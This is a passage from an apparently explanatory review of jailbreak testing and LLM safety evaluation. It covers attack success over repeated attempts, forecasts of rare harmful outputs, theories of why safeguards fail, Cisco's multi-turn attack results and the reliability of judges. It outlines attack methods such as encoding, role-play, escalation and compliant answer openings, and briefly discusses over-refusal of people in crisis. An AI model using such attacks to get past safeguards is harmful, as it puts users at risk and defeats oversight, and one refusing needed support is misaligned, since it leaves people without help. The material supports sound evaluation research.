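The ranking of attacks or models can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes the letters of a prompt did worse with one attempt than an attack that uses a specially trained model, but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the other attack, according to one of the judges. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer plain requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after 1,000 samples. A comparison of attacks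 or models therefore needs to include the number of attempts.

Related methods are designed to get more information from a small number of attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also fits a beta distribution, but varies the number of attempts from one question to the next. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a mixture of several beta distributions and gives a formula, with a 95% interval, for the chance of success on all k attempts. If success means a safe response, this is the worst-case safe rate over k repeats of the same attack. A mixture might suit safety data better than a single beta distribution, since it can represent one group of requests that almost never get an unsafe response and another that usually do.

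All these forecasts apply to one attack, repeated on similar requests and scored by the same judge. Feng and colleagues caution that the fitted values may change with different requests. A fit to independent repeats also cannot predict what happens when an attacker learns from each refusal or switches to another method.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Developers face the same problem on a larger scale. A test may contain a thousand prompts, while users of a deployed model send billions, so the worst prompt in deployment will probably be worse than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic and two academic partners, tried to predict how much worse.

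Jones and colleagues estimated, for each test prompt, the probability p of a harmful response, even if every response so far had been safe. They converted p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that at high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as that score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to estimate the highest score among many more prompts.

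They tested this on prompts seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. Using 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the misses could be very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

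Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 full responses to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for keywords. The average error was much smaller in this test, a factor of about 1.5. But they assumed that deployment prompts resemble the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt to the model. They also checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude.

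The assumption about prompts can fail badly. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the same method to real user prompts that had been marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of their examples, one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. Ten billion deployment prompts would include about a hundred of these, but a test of a million would probably include none, so a line fitted to the test results would give no information about them.

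Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, they used a version of the training meant to change the model as little as possible, and the median reduction was a factor of 3.3.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate small probabilities of harmful responses to a single prompt from fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, then sample from the altered model. To correct for the alteration, they weight each response by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The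 method needs access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most proprietary models. Its accuracy is also limited by the accuracy of the judge that decides which responses are harmful.

Angell and colleagues used this tool to measure the effect of harmless rewording. They had another model rephrase 309 of the StrongREJECT requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past any safeguard. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst of the 25 versions. So even a very precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how a model treats the request in general. Estimates over many wordings were a better guide. Using a random 30% of the rephrased prompts, they closely predicted the highest risks among the other 70%, though this was easier because versions of the same request could fall in both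 groups.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not the altered one, and periodically shift effort towards partly written responses that seem likely to lead to the rare event. They report that this gives more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling. Such estimates are hard to check because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, direct sampling is impractical for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. That paper proposes a scoring rule for comparing estimates in this range.

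### How precise is a rate from 100 requests?

Even without forecasting, a worst-case rate estimated from 100 requests is imprecise. The table gives 95% Wilson confidence intervals for the same four text models.

| Model | Requests that survived all 30 attacks | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 100 | 2.8 to 12.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4 of 100 | 1.6 to 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 100 | 0.6 to 7.0 |
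| Qwen3-VL | 0 of 100 | 0 to 3.7 |

The interval of 2% to 13% given earlier for GPT-5.2 comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which is slightly more cautious. The textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, doesn't work for counts this small. It would give Gemini 3 Pro a lower limit below zero and Qwen3-VL an interval of zero width, wrongly implying that 100 failures prove it can never resist. For this reason, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests.

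Bootstrapping, which resamples the data, doesn't solve the problem either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations of how often nominal 95% intervals for yes-or-no scores contain the true value. With 15 items, bootstrap intervals contained it 69% of the time and Wilson intervals 96%. With 100 items, the figures were 91% and 95%.

The attacked averages are also less certain than they would be with roughly 3,000 independent attempts, because the 30 attempts on one request tend to succeed or fail together. If all the attempts were independent, the margin of error on GPT-5.2's 54.26% would be about 2 points. With the spread in the beta illustration above, it is about 6 points, which makes GPT-5.2's 8-point lead over Grok 4.1 Fast less certain too.

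Comparing models request by request can recover some of that precision. All the models faced the same requests, and a request that is hard to break on one model may well be hard on another. McNemar's test removes this shared difficulty by looking only at requests where the two models had different results. Suppose one model survives on 30 of 100 requests and another on 20. If these are treated as separate samples, the difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.10). But if the second model's 20 are all among the first model's 30, then the first did better on ten requests and worse on none, and the probability of a result this lopsided by chance is about 0.002.

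Very small counts can be inconclusive even when results are paired by request. GPT-5.2 survived on six requests and Gemini 3 Pro on two. Even if Gemini's two are among GPT-5.2's six, that leaves four requests on which only GPT-5.2 survived and none on which only Gemini did, a split that chance would produce one time in eight. The split between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL is six to none (p ≈ 0.03), but this is the most extreme of the six comparisons among the four models, and it isn't significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. If the true rates were 6% and 2%, testers using separate samples would need about 370 requests per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

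## Why do safeguards that stop plain requests fail against disguised ones?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations. Safety training may cover a narrower range of inputs than the rest of a model's training. Training a model to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Whether a model refuses may depend on the first few words of its answer. Filters that check messages one at a time may miss a harmful purpose spread over a conversation. Each explanation has some evidence, but none accounts for all the failures.

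The explanations also affect how to interpret a test score. If a model has learned to refuse only certain kinds of prompt, a test made of those prompts will make it look safer than it is.

### Safety training covers a narrower range of inputs

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of books, websites and code, in many languages and formats. Safety training comes later and uses far fewer examples. The model may therefore understand a harmful request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse harmful requests in that form.

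*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) called this problem mismatched generalisation. The study tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all long superseded. GPT-4 sometimes answered encoded versions of harmful requests that it refused in plain English. The encoded requests mostly failed on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo because it couldn't read them. A more capable model can therefore be easier to attack, unless its safety training keeps pace with its abilities.

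Newer results fit this explanation less well. In the MLCommons test of October 2026, encoding tricks succeeded only slightly more often than plain requests. Developers may have extended safety training to encoded text, or the open-weight models in that test may have been bad at decoding it. Attackers also don't need unusual formats. The most effective of Angell and colleagues' ordinary rewordings made Phi-4 far more likely to give a harmful response.

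A supporter of the explanation could reply that safety training hadn't covered that wording either. But they could say the same about any attack that works, and outsiders can't check the claim without seeing the training data.

### Helpfulness competes with refusal

Training rewards a model both for following instructions and for refusing harmful requests. An attacker can make these goals conflict by writing a prompt in which refusing would break another instruction, such as one to play a particular role.

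Some attacks add instructions that discourage the model from refusing. When Wei and colleagues changed these instructions so that they no longer discouraged refusal, the attacks succeeded less often. This suggests that the conflict between following the instructions and refusing the request contributed to the attacks' success, not just the extra text.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that open-weight models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Some jailbreaks, but not all, weakened the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal largely intact. Narrow training can't easily explain those cases, because the model still represented the request as harmful.

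On plain requests, a model can do well at both helpfulness and refusal. In tests on user well-being, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single requests involving clear risk and refused only 0.075% of harmless ones. If helpfulness undermines refusal, it seems to do so mainly when an attacker writes a prompt that sets the two against each other. Safety training may not have covered such prompts, in which case this explanation overlaps with the previous one.

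### Refusal may depend on the first few words

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. An answer that opens with an apology is likely to continue as a refusal.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared open-weight models before and after safety training and found that the training had mainly changed the first few tokens of answers to harmful requests. Even a model without safety training usually refused when given the opening words of a refusal. A safety-trained model often went on to give harmful content when its answer was started with compliant words, so an attack may only need to change how the answer begins.

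The researchers then trained a model on examples of answers that start out harmful and turn into refusals. The model became more resistant to several kinds of attack, though not immune. This is fairly strong evidence, because changing the supposed cause also changed the effect.

However, they worked with small models that are now old. Another reason for doubt is that Ma and colleagues' classifier labelled many GPT-5.2 responses as both refusals and unsafe. Unless most of those labels are wrong, the model often refused and then gave harmful content anyway, which shouldn't happen often if the opening words determine the rest.

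### Filters can miss intent spread over a conversation

Some safeguards are separate from the model, such as a filter that blocks harmful messages. A filter that checks each message on its own can pass every message in a conversation whose overall purpose is harmful.

Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, describes an example from Anthropic in which a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. The individual questions may look harmless, but together they can reveal that the user intends to target vulnerable people.

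A filter that checks each message separately can miss a harmful request spread over several messages. A filter that reads the whole conversation wouldn't have this limitation. But the limitation can't explain why models themselves comply with such requests, since a model normally receives the entire conversation each time it answers.

The number of messages may not be the main problem either. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eight models' refusal rates after a single exchange with the share of their longer runs that end in a refusal. It uses AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for models that can use tools. The two rates differed by about 6 percentage points on average, with four models refusing more often in the longer runs and four less often.

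The comparison was not controlled, because the prompts and tools also differed. The longer runs came from multi-step tasks, not from an attacker responding to refusals. Still, the even split suggests that extra turns do not weaken a model's safeguards much unless someone uses them to adapt the attack.

### Why fixed prompts flatter a model

A developer who trains a model on twenty published attacks can raise its score on them to 100% without preparing it for new attacks. This can even happen by accident, since published prompts can end up in training data. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that a model may do well on a test by recognising the questions, and recommends new and varied questions.

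If a filter blocks a prompt because of one phrase, a static test records a safe response, but an adaptive attacker can try again without the phrase. Passing a static test is therefore only weak evidence that a safeguard is strong, although failing one is good evidence of a weakness.

Defences reported as strong have often failed once testers adapted their attacks to them. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* cites a Google DeepMind report on indirect prompt injection as evidence that non-adaptive tests can create false confidence. In this kind of attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Some systems, however, have withstood broad searches for an adaptive attack that works.

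A new model may also score better on tests that use fixed attacks mostly because it is more capable, not because it is safer. Cisco cites a meta-analysis by Ren and colleagues, which found that scores on these tests correlate closely with a model's general capability and the computing power used to train it. The correlation was relatively low for attacks that adapt.

### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

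In a May 2026 report, Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, compared fixed and adaptive attacks on 15 closed models (those whose parameters are not public) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Newer versions have since replaced several of these models.

Cisco sent each model the same 2,006 single-turn prompts, for a total of 30,090. It also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks, about 466 per model, in which the attacker could change approach based on the model's answers. It measured the share of attacks that succeeded.

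The single-turn prompts in Cisco's study were already attacks, chosen partly for their high success rates. The study therefore compares fixed attacks with adaptive ones and has no baseline of plain requests.

The table gives each attack's success rate against nine of the models. Nova Lite's single-turn rate comes from subtracting the published change from its multi-turn rate.

| Model | Single-turn (%) | Multi-turn (%) | Change (points) |
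|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 43.47 | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74 | 23.50 | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 | −26.16 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 | −34.74 |

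At least ten of the 15 models, including all five Claude models, did worse against multi-turn attacks. GPT-5.4's rate rose ninefold and Gemini 3 Pro's fourfold, although Gemini's rise was much larger in percentage points.

A model's failure rate on single-turn attacks was a poor predictor of its failure rate on multi-turn attacks. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off both failed on about 34% of single-turn attacks. On multi-turn attacks, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest failure rate of all 15 models, at 8%, and Grok had the highest, at 88%.

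The multi-turn rates are less precise than the number of attacks suggests, because those attacks came from only about 97 conversations per model. For GPT-5.4, the 95% margin of error would be about 4 points if every attack were independent, but about 9 points if all attacks in a conversation succeeded or failed together. Either way, the rise from 2.74% is too large to be due to chance. The order of the eight models with multi-turn rates between 8% and 16% is much less certain.

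### Does adversarial testing always give a lower safety score?

In Cisco's tests, Amazon's three Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks much better than single-turn ones, so adaptive attacks don't always succeed more often than fixed ones. Cisco didn't send any plain requests, so its results don show whether attacks always lower a model's score compared with plain requests. MLCommons tested both, and three of its eight models scored safer under attack.

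A disguise that confuses the model or triggers a refusal can raise the average safety score, but a real attacker can drop a method that doesn't work. Letting an attacker use multi-turn attacks as well as fixed single-turn prompts therefore can't make a request any safer. Multi-turn attacks succeeded against Nova Lite 28.87% of the time, but that doesn't show the model is safe from an attacker who can also send the single-turn prompts, which succeeded 63.61% of the time.

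The Nova models may have done better on the multi-turn attacks than on the single-turn ones partly because the two sets sought different material. Cisco found that single-turn failures were most common for hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The multi-turn categories it reports include murder, bomb threats and attempts to extract a model's prompt. A model with weak safeguards against profanity but strong ones against violence could do badly on the single-turn attacks and well on the multi-turn ones.

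Nova 2 Lite's apparent improvement may also partly reflect how Cisco counted successes. Cisco's multi-turn rate is the share of attacks that succeeded, and conversations contained about 4.8 attacks on average. If Nova 2 Lite's failures all came in a few conversations, attackers succeeded in about 8% of conversations. If each failure came in a different conversation, they succeeded in about 38%, slightly above the model's single-turn rate of 34%. Cisco doesn't report success rates per conversation.

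The results also don't show how the Nova models would fare against someone who had studied their safeguards. Cisco's attackers could respond to a model's answers, but Cisco doesn't report tailoring attacks to each model, the approach Carlini and colleagues would recommend.

### What the results suggest about the causes

Turning on reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers, cut Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn attack success rate from 88.30% to 43.47% and its single-turn rate by about 10 points. Cisco ran the same tests with reasoning on and off, so this is the closest the study comes to a controlled comparison.

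The drop fits the idea that refusals depend on the opening words of an answer. A model that reasons first writes a lot about the request before it starts its reply, so an attack that affects only the opening may be less effective. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, also found that OpenAI's o1 models generally resisted attacks better when they used more computation for reasoning, with some important exceptions.

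But Cisco didn't test why reasoning helped Grok. The reasoning mode may have had different safety training, for example, or may be better at recognising what a user wants. With reasoning on, more than two in five multi-turn attacks still succeeded.

Of the five multi-turn attack strategies Cisco compared, gradual escalation had the lowest success rate across all models, at 20.04%, and role-play had the highest, at 29.89%. This is evidence against the idea that models fail mainly because harmful intent is spread over a conversation, since gradual escalation should then have worked especially well. The ten-point range is only suggestive, because the strategies may not have been equally well executed.

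The differences between models were far larger. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models differed by between 79.51 and 89.25 points. Grok with reasoning off did badly against all five conversation strategies.

No single mechanism stood out among the single-turn attacks. Attacks that manipulate the model's instructions, which a conflict between goals would explain, succeeded 23.68% of the time. Attacks that exploit how a model breaks text into tokens succeeded 22.58% of the time, and narrow safety training seems a more natural explanation for those. One group of paraphrased prompts succeeded 29.21% of the time, which again suggests that attackers can do well without unusual formats.

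Cisco's commercial interest is a reason for some caution. In a blog post about the study, Cisco argues that if no model can withstand repeated attacks by itself, protection has to move outside the model. Cisco sells such protection, a product called AI Defense, and says the findings are meant to inform products of this kind. Cisco also selected the prompts, and the report relied on success labels from Cisco's own testing process without rechecking them.

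None of this makes the figures wrong, but an independent replication would be valuable. The blog post also claims more than the data support when it calls multi-turn vulnerability a structural property of current frontier models. All 15 models failed on some multi-turn attacks, but the three Nova models were more vulnerable to single-turn ones.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* quotes Amy Chang, a co-author of Cisco's study, as saying that external guardrails reduce the risk without eliminating it. The study didn't measure how much they help, because it tested the models without the extra filters and instructions that a finished product might have.

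### Anthropic on single prompts and refusal rates

Developers have also begun to criticise single-prompt tests. In *Building strong safety evaluations*, a set of recommendations published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic's engineering team writes that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", where an eval is a test of a model's behaviour.

Anthropic objects to testing models with single prompts because people often extract harmful information by escalating gradually. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's warning that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Cisco's figures support this for most of the models it tested. But testing only with conversations would have missed the Nova models' greatest weakness, so testers need both kinds of test.

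Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. According to Business Standard, the tested model fails if any of its responses in the conversation is inappropriate. This worst-case rule lowers scores even if the model behaves no worse in later turns than in the first. If a model has an independent 2% chance of failing at each turn, it passes 98% of single-prompt tests but only about 90% of five-turn conversations. A fair comparison of single-prompt and multi-turn results would also report how often the model fails at each turn.

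Anthropic criticizes refusal rates as a measure of safety because a model that refuses every question about suicide or self-harm could score very well while giving no support to someone who needs it. According to Ryan, the company considers refusing to engage with someone in crisis a failure in itself. In biology and cybersecurity, where many questions have legitimate uses, Anthropic wants models to help with those uses but withhold operational details that could enable harm.

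Most of the safe rates in the tests above count a clear refusal as safe. That is reasonable for a request to build a phishing website, but it could make a model look better than it is at supporting a person in distress. Anthropic's remedy is to measure both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Scale AI's Fortress already does this with pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. For a conversation about self-harm, testers also have to judge the quality of the answer, which refusal counts don't measure.

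## How much do automatic judges distort the two rates?

If an automatic judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, it lowers the average safety rate under attack by at most 2 points. Over 30 independent attempts per request, it would mark as broken 45% of the requests that the model always answered safely. Missed harms raise both rates, but they usually matter less in the worst case, because a broken request counts as safe only if the judge misses every harmful response to it.

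### What each kind of judge calls harmful

The simplest judge searches a response for fixed refusal phrases and labels the response harmful if it finds none. It takes almost no compute, but it labels some harmless responses harmful and misses some harmful ones.

Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) trained the classifier Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million labelled examples, using other Qwen models to label much of the data. Qwen3Guard labels responses as safe, unsafe or controversial, where controversial means that the harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. Strict mode counts controversial responses as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. Ma and colleagues used Qwen3Guard to calculate their averages under attack, but don't name the mode when they define their metrics.

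Qwen reports F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged responses that are harmful with the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags. The four-billion-parameter version averaged 83.7 out of 100 on seven English test sets, with scores from 69.8 to 92.7. That average uses whichever mode did better on each set, so a tester who must choose one mode in advance should expect a slightly lower average.

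The third kind of judge is a general language model with a written rubric. The rubric determines which responses count as harmful. It may require that the response contain specific, usable information, or only that the tested model complied with the request.

People are the usual standard for checking the other three, but they also need a definition of "harmful". In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people scored responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 and above counted as harmful. Instructions that wouldn't work still counted as harmful if the model had tried to comply.

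### How small errors grow over thirty attempts

Let f be the share of safe responses that a judge wrongly flags, and m the share of harmful responses that it misses. If a request draws h harmful responses in K attempts, and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that the request counts as safe is

m^h × (1 − f)^(K − h).

For a model that never gives a harmful response, h is zero and only false alarms affect its scores. The table shows the scores such a model would receive with 30 attempts per request.

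| False-alarm rate (%) | Attacked average (%) | Worst-case safe rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.5 | 86 |
| 1 | 99 | 74 |
| 2 | 98 | 55 |
| 5 | 95 | 21 |
| 9 | 91 | 6 |

In the last row, a perfectly safe model gets the same worst-case rate as GPT-5.2 in Ma and colleagues' test. GPT-5.2 did give harmful answers there, and the paper prints some of them. But a low worst-case rate is weak evidence by itself unless the judge's false-alarm rate is well under 1%.

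A judge is less likely to miss every harmful response to a request when repeated attempts produce more of them. Suppose a judge misses 16.4% of harmful responses, as the MLCommons judge did when Maple and colleagues compared it with human labels. If misses are independent, a request with one harmful response has a 16.4% chance of passing as safe, a request with two has a 2.7% chance, and a request with three has a 0.4% chance. Misses therefore matter most for strong models, which may give only one harmful response to a request.

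Real errors aren't independent. A judge that misreads one reply to a request may also misread similar replies, which concentrates the false alarms on fewer requests. With 100 requests and 30 attempts each, a 2% false-alarm rate gives a fully safe model 60 false alarms. The worst-case rate would drop by 2 points if they all fell on two requests, but by 60 points if each fell on a different request. Misses can cluster too. A judge that can't read encoded text may miss every encoded answer, and more attempts that produce encoded answers won't expose the failure.

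### Answers that comply but give nothing useful

A model can agree to a harmful request and then produce generic advice or made-up instructions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier research in which a large fraction of supposed jailbreaks produced answers that were invented or useless in practice. It also cites research on models that write harmful-sounding but deliberately false answers, which fool safety classifiers.

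A yes-or-no judge has to count a weak answer as either harmful or not. Graded scoring, such as the StrongREJECT judge's harmfulness score from 0 to 1, lets a weak answer count less than a detailed one. The separate MLCommons scale for usable help has a similar purpose.

Much of this benefit disappears when testers turn the score back into a yes or no. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted scores above 0.5 as harmful, while Angell and colleagues, who also used a 0 to 1 scale, required at least 0.75. If the two scales were equivalent, a response scoring 0.6 would be a successful attack in the first study and a safe response in the second. Testers could avoid the cut-off by averaging the highest score for each request. That average would be lower if the worst responses were weak answers than if they were detailed instructions, though taking the highest of 30 scores also picks out the judge's most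 extreme mistakes.

Whether an empty answer should count depends on the purpose of the test. It gives an attacker little, but it shows that the safeguard failed, and a more capable model might have filled in the details.

### GPT-5.2's unsafe refusals

Qwen3Guard labelled at least 26.5% of GPT-5.2's responses to attacks as both refusals and unsafe. These responses make up at least 33% of the model's refusals. The same share of refusals is at least 31% for Gemini 3 Pro, 30% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 21% for Qwen3-VL.

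Ma and colleagues don't say how often harmful content actually followed a refusal. They describe Gemini 3 Pro giving harmful content and then adding a disclaimer, which a classifier might label as both a refusal and unsafe. This explanation is harder to accept for GPT-5.2, because they praise its "calibrated refusals".

The classifier may instead be mislabeling refusals as unsafe. Qwen3Guard processes the conversation as well as the response, so a long, hostile prompt might affect how it labels a harmless refusal. Its strict mode could also label refusals as unsafe because they discuss a sensitive topic. Qwen3Guard doesn't seem to mislabel refusals in general, though, since it rated as safe 96.67% of GPT-5.2's responses to StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. Any such errors are probably specific to the attack prompts.

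If all the overlapping responses were harmless, GPT-5.2's average under attack would be at least its refusal rate of 80.76%, and the drop from its benchmark average would be at most 11 points instead of 37. The published figures don't show whether these responses were harmless, but a reader could find out by reading a few dozen of them.

The worst-case rate relies on the judge that came with each attack, so the least reliable judges have a disproportionate influence on it. Suppose 25 of the 30 attacks had perfect judges and the other five had judges that wrongly flagged 20% of safe responses. Only 0.8^5, or 33%, of the requests that the model defended against all 30 attacks would count as safe, even though the average false-alarm rate across the attacks would be 3.3%.

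GPT-5.2's worst-case safe rate is 6% in the paper but 82% on *A Safety Report*, a project web page run by Ma, Wang and colleagues, and the difference is unexplained. Both sources give 4% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model that resists every attack on 82% of requests must have at least 82% of its responses judged safe by the judges in use, but Qwen3Guard passed only 54% of GPT-5.2's. Some of the page's other figures also differ from the paper's, so it may describe an earlier round of analysis. The paper's 6% is better documented, with a definition and a full table, but anyone quoting it should know about the 82% figure.

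### How reliable are current judges?

Changing only the wording of a judge's instructions can change its verdicts a lot. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to each of the 400 plain HarmBench requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled every response under twelve versions of the judge instructions, which all defined harm as specific information that someone could act on.

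DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version of the judge's instructions, while GPT-4.1's varied by only about 2 points. Some versions included an instruction to assess each claim separately or gave the judge the role of an expert, but these choices made less difference than ordinary rewording. For one model, results differed by up to 20.1 points across three versions with the same structure and role. DeepSeek V3 ranked last under every version, but models with closer scores, such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often changed order.

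Most of this variation came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the set. Their rate varied by 39.6 points, while no other category's varied by more than 5.4. Whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful depends on interpretation, so the headline figure of 24 points probably overstates the problem for tests about weapons or crime. But the rate for chemical and biological requests still varied by 4.3 points, which is large relative to its average of 5.5%.

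Zhang had no human labels, so the study shows that the versions disagree but not which is right. It also used no attacks.

The study behind *A Coin Flip for Safety* covers both gaps. The researchers put 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models, both plainly and with four kinds of attack. A StrongREJECT judge scored the responses, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. They agreed with it on only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, as 78% harmful, but its counts and its description of the scores both point to a harmless majority.)

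The researchers then tested four other judges against the human labels. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would score 50%, many results were close to chance. Average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a caption. Moving the cut-off between safe and harmful didn't help much. One judge, JailJudge, could barely rank harmful responses above harmless ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

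The title is easy to misread because the judges saw only responses that another judge had already flagged. Most attacks end in an obvious refusal, and the study left those out. If 90% of cases were obvious and a judge got them all right but guessed on the rest, it would still be right 95% of the time. The study shows that judges are poor at the difficult cases, and a worst-case rate depends on those cases because it is based on the most harmful-seeming response to each request.

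False alarms inflate the reported success rate most for attacks that try many times. One of the four attacks repeats a request up to 10,000 times with small random changes, which gives the judge thousands of chances to make this mistake. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

Judges for image-and-text tests can do better when they have a reference answer. Li and Liu (2026), in *EviSafe*, tested eleven vision-language models with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For each case, the judge received a description of the relevant evidence and the correct decision, but not the image. Its choice among four labels, from a normal answer to a refusal, matched human annotators on 92.5% of 200 records. With a sample that size, the 95% interval is about 88% to 95%.

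The 92.5% agreement is far better than 57%, but the tests aren't comparable. Li and Liu avoided highly adversarial prompts and didn't restrict the human check to responses that another judge had flagged. GPT-5.4 also wrote much of the reference material it later used as a judge. Even 92.5% agreement would be too low for measuring a worst-case rate over 30 attempts. If all the disagreements were independent false alarms, a perfectly safe model would be judged safe on all 30 attempts only about 10% of the time. Some of the disagreements were probably confusions between two safe labels, which wouldn't lower that score.

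### What testers can correct

If testers know a judge's two error rates, they can correct an average. Let a be the share of responses that the judge flags. The estimated share that is really harmful is

(a − f) / (1 − m − f).

The judge's error rates have to be measured on the same kind of responses as those in the test. For example, when the formula uses the error rates from Maple and colleagues' check of the MLCommons judge, it gives an impossible harmful share of −42% for the benchmark's responses under attack. Testers need people to label a random sample of responses from each model and attack, including responses the judge passed.

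*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. This removes false alarms but can't account for harmful responses the judge missed, since people read only flagged responses. It can also lower the rate too much when a request has several flagged responses. If one flag in five is right, a single flag means a 20% chance that the model failed, but ten independent flags mean an 89% chance that it failed at least once. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

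It may be easier to check by hand the responses that determine a worst-case rate than to estimate the judge's error rates. GPT-5.2 failed on 94 of 100 requests. A person could read the flagged responses to each of those 94 until one proved harmful, then read all 180 responses to the other six. If the first flagged response were harmful every time, that would be 274 of the 3,000 responses. Wrong flags would raise the number, and some responses are long conversations.

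Ma and colleagues' two rates come from different judges. Using one judge for every condition would remove that difference, but the judge could still be more accurate in some conditions than in others. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests but up to 58% of the larger Gemma model's. Zhang suggests publishing the judge's exact instructions and reporting the range of results across several wordings of them.

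A panel of judges is a less promising remedy. On some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. A judge usually mislabelled a response when all the others had, so adding more judges of the same kind would mostly repeat the error.

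## Does the gap look the same for image inputs and generated images?

In the published results, the gap looks different for images than for text. In the January 2026 tests by Ma and colleagues, GPT-5.2's average safe rate on text fell by 37 points under attack, but on prompts that included images it rose by 5. For the two image generators they tested, the published safe rate falls under attack, but it rises if refusals are counted as safe in both tests.

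This doesn't mean that images are safer than text. The attacks on image inputs were all static. For text, Ma and colleagues had counted the worst result from many attacks on the same request, but they didn't do this for images. The benchmark and attack tests also used different requests and, for the image generators, different judges.

### Where the harm lies when a prompt includes an image

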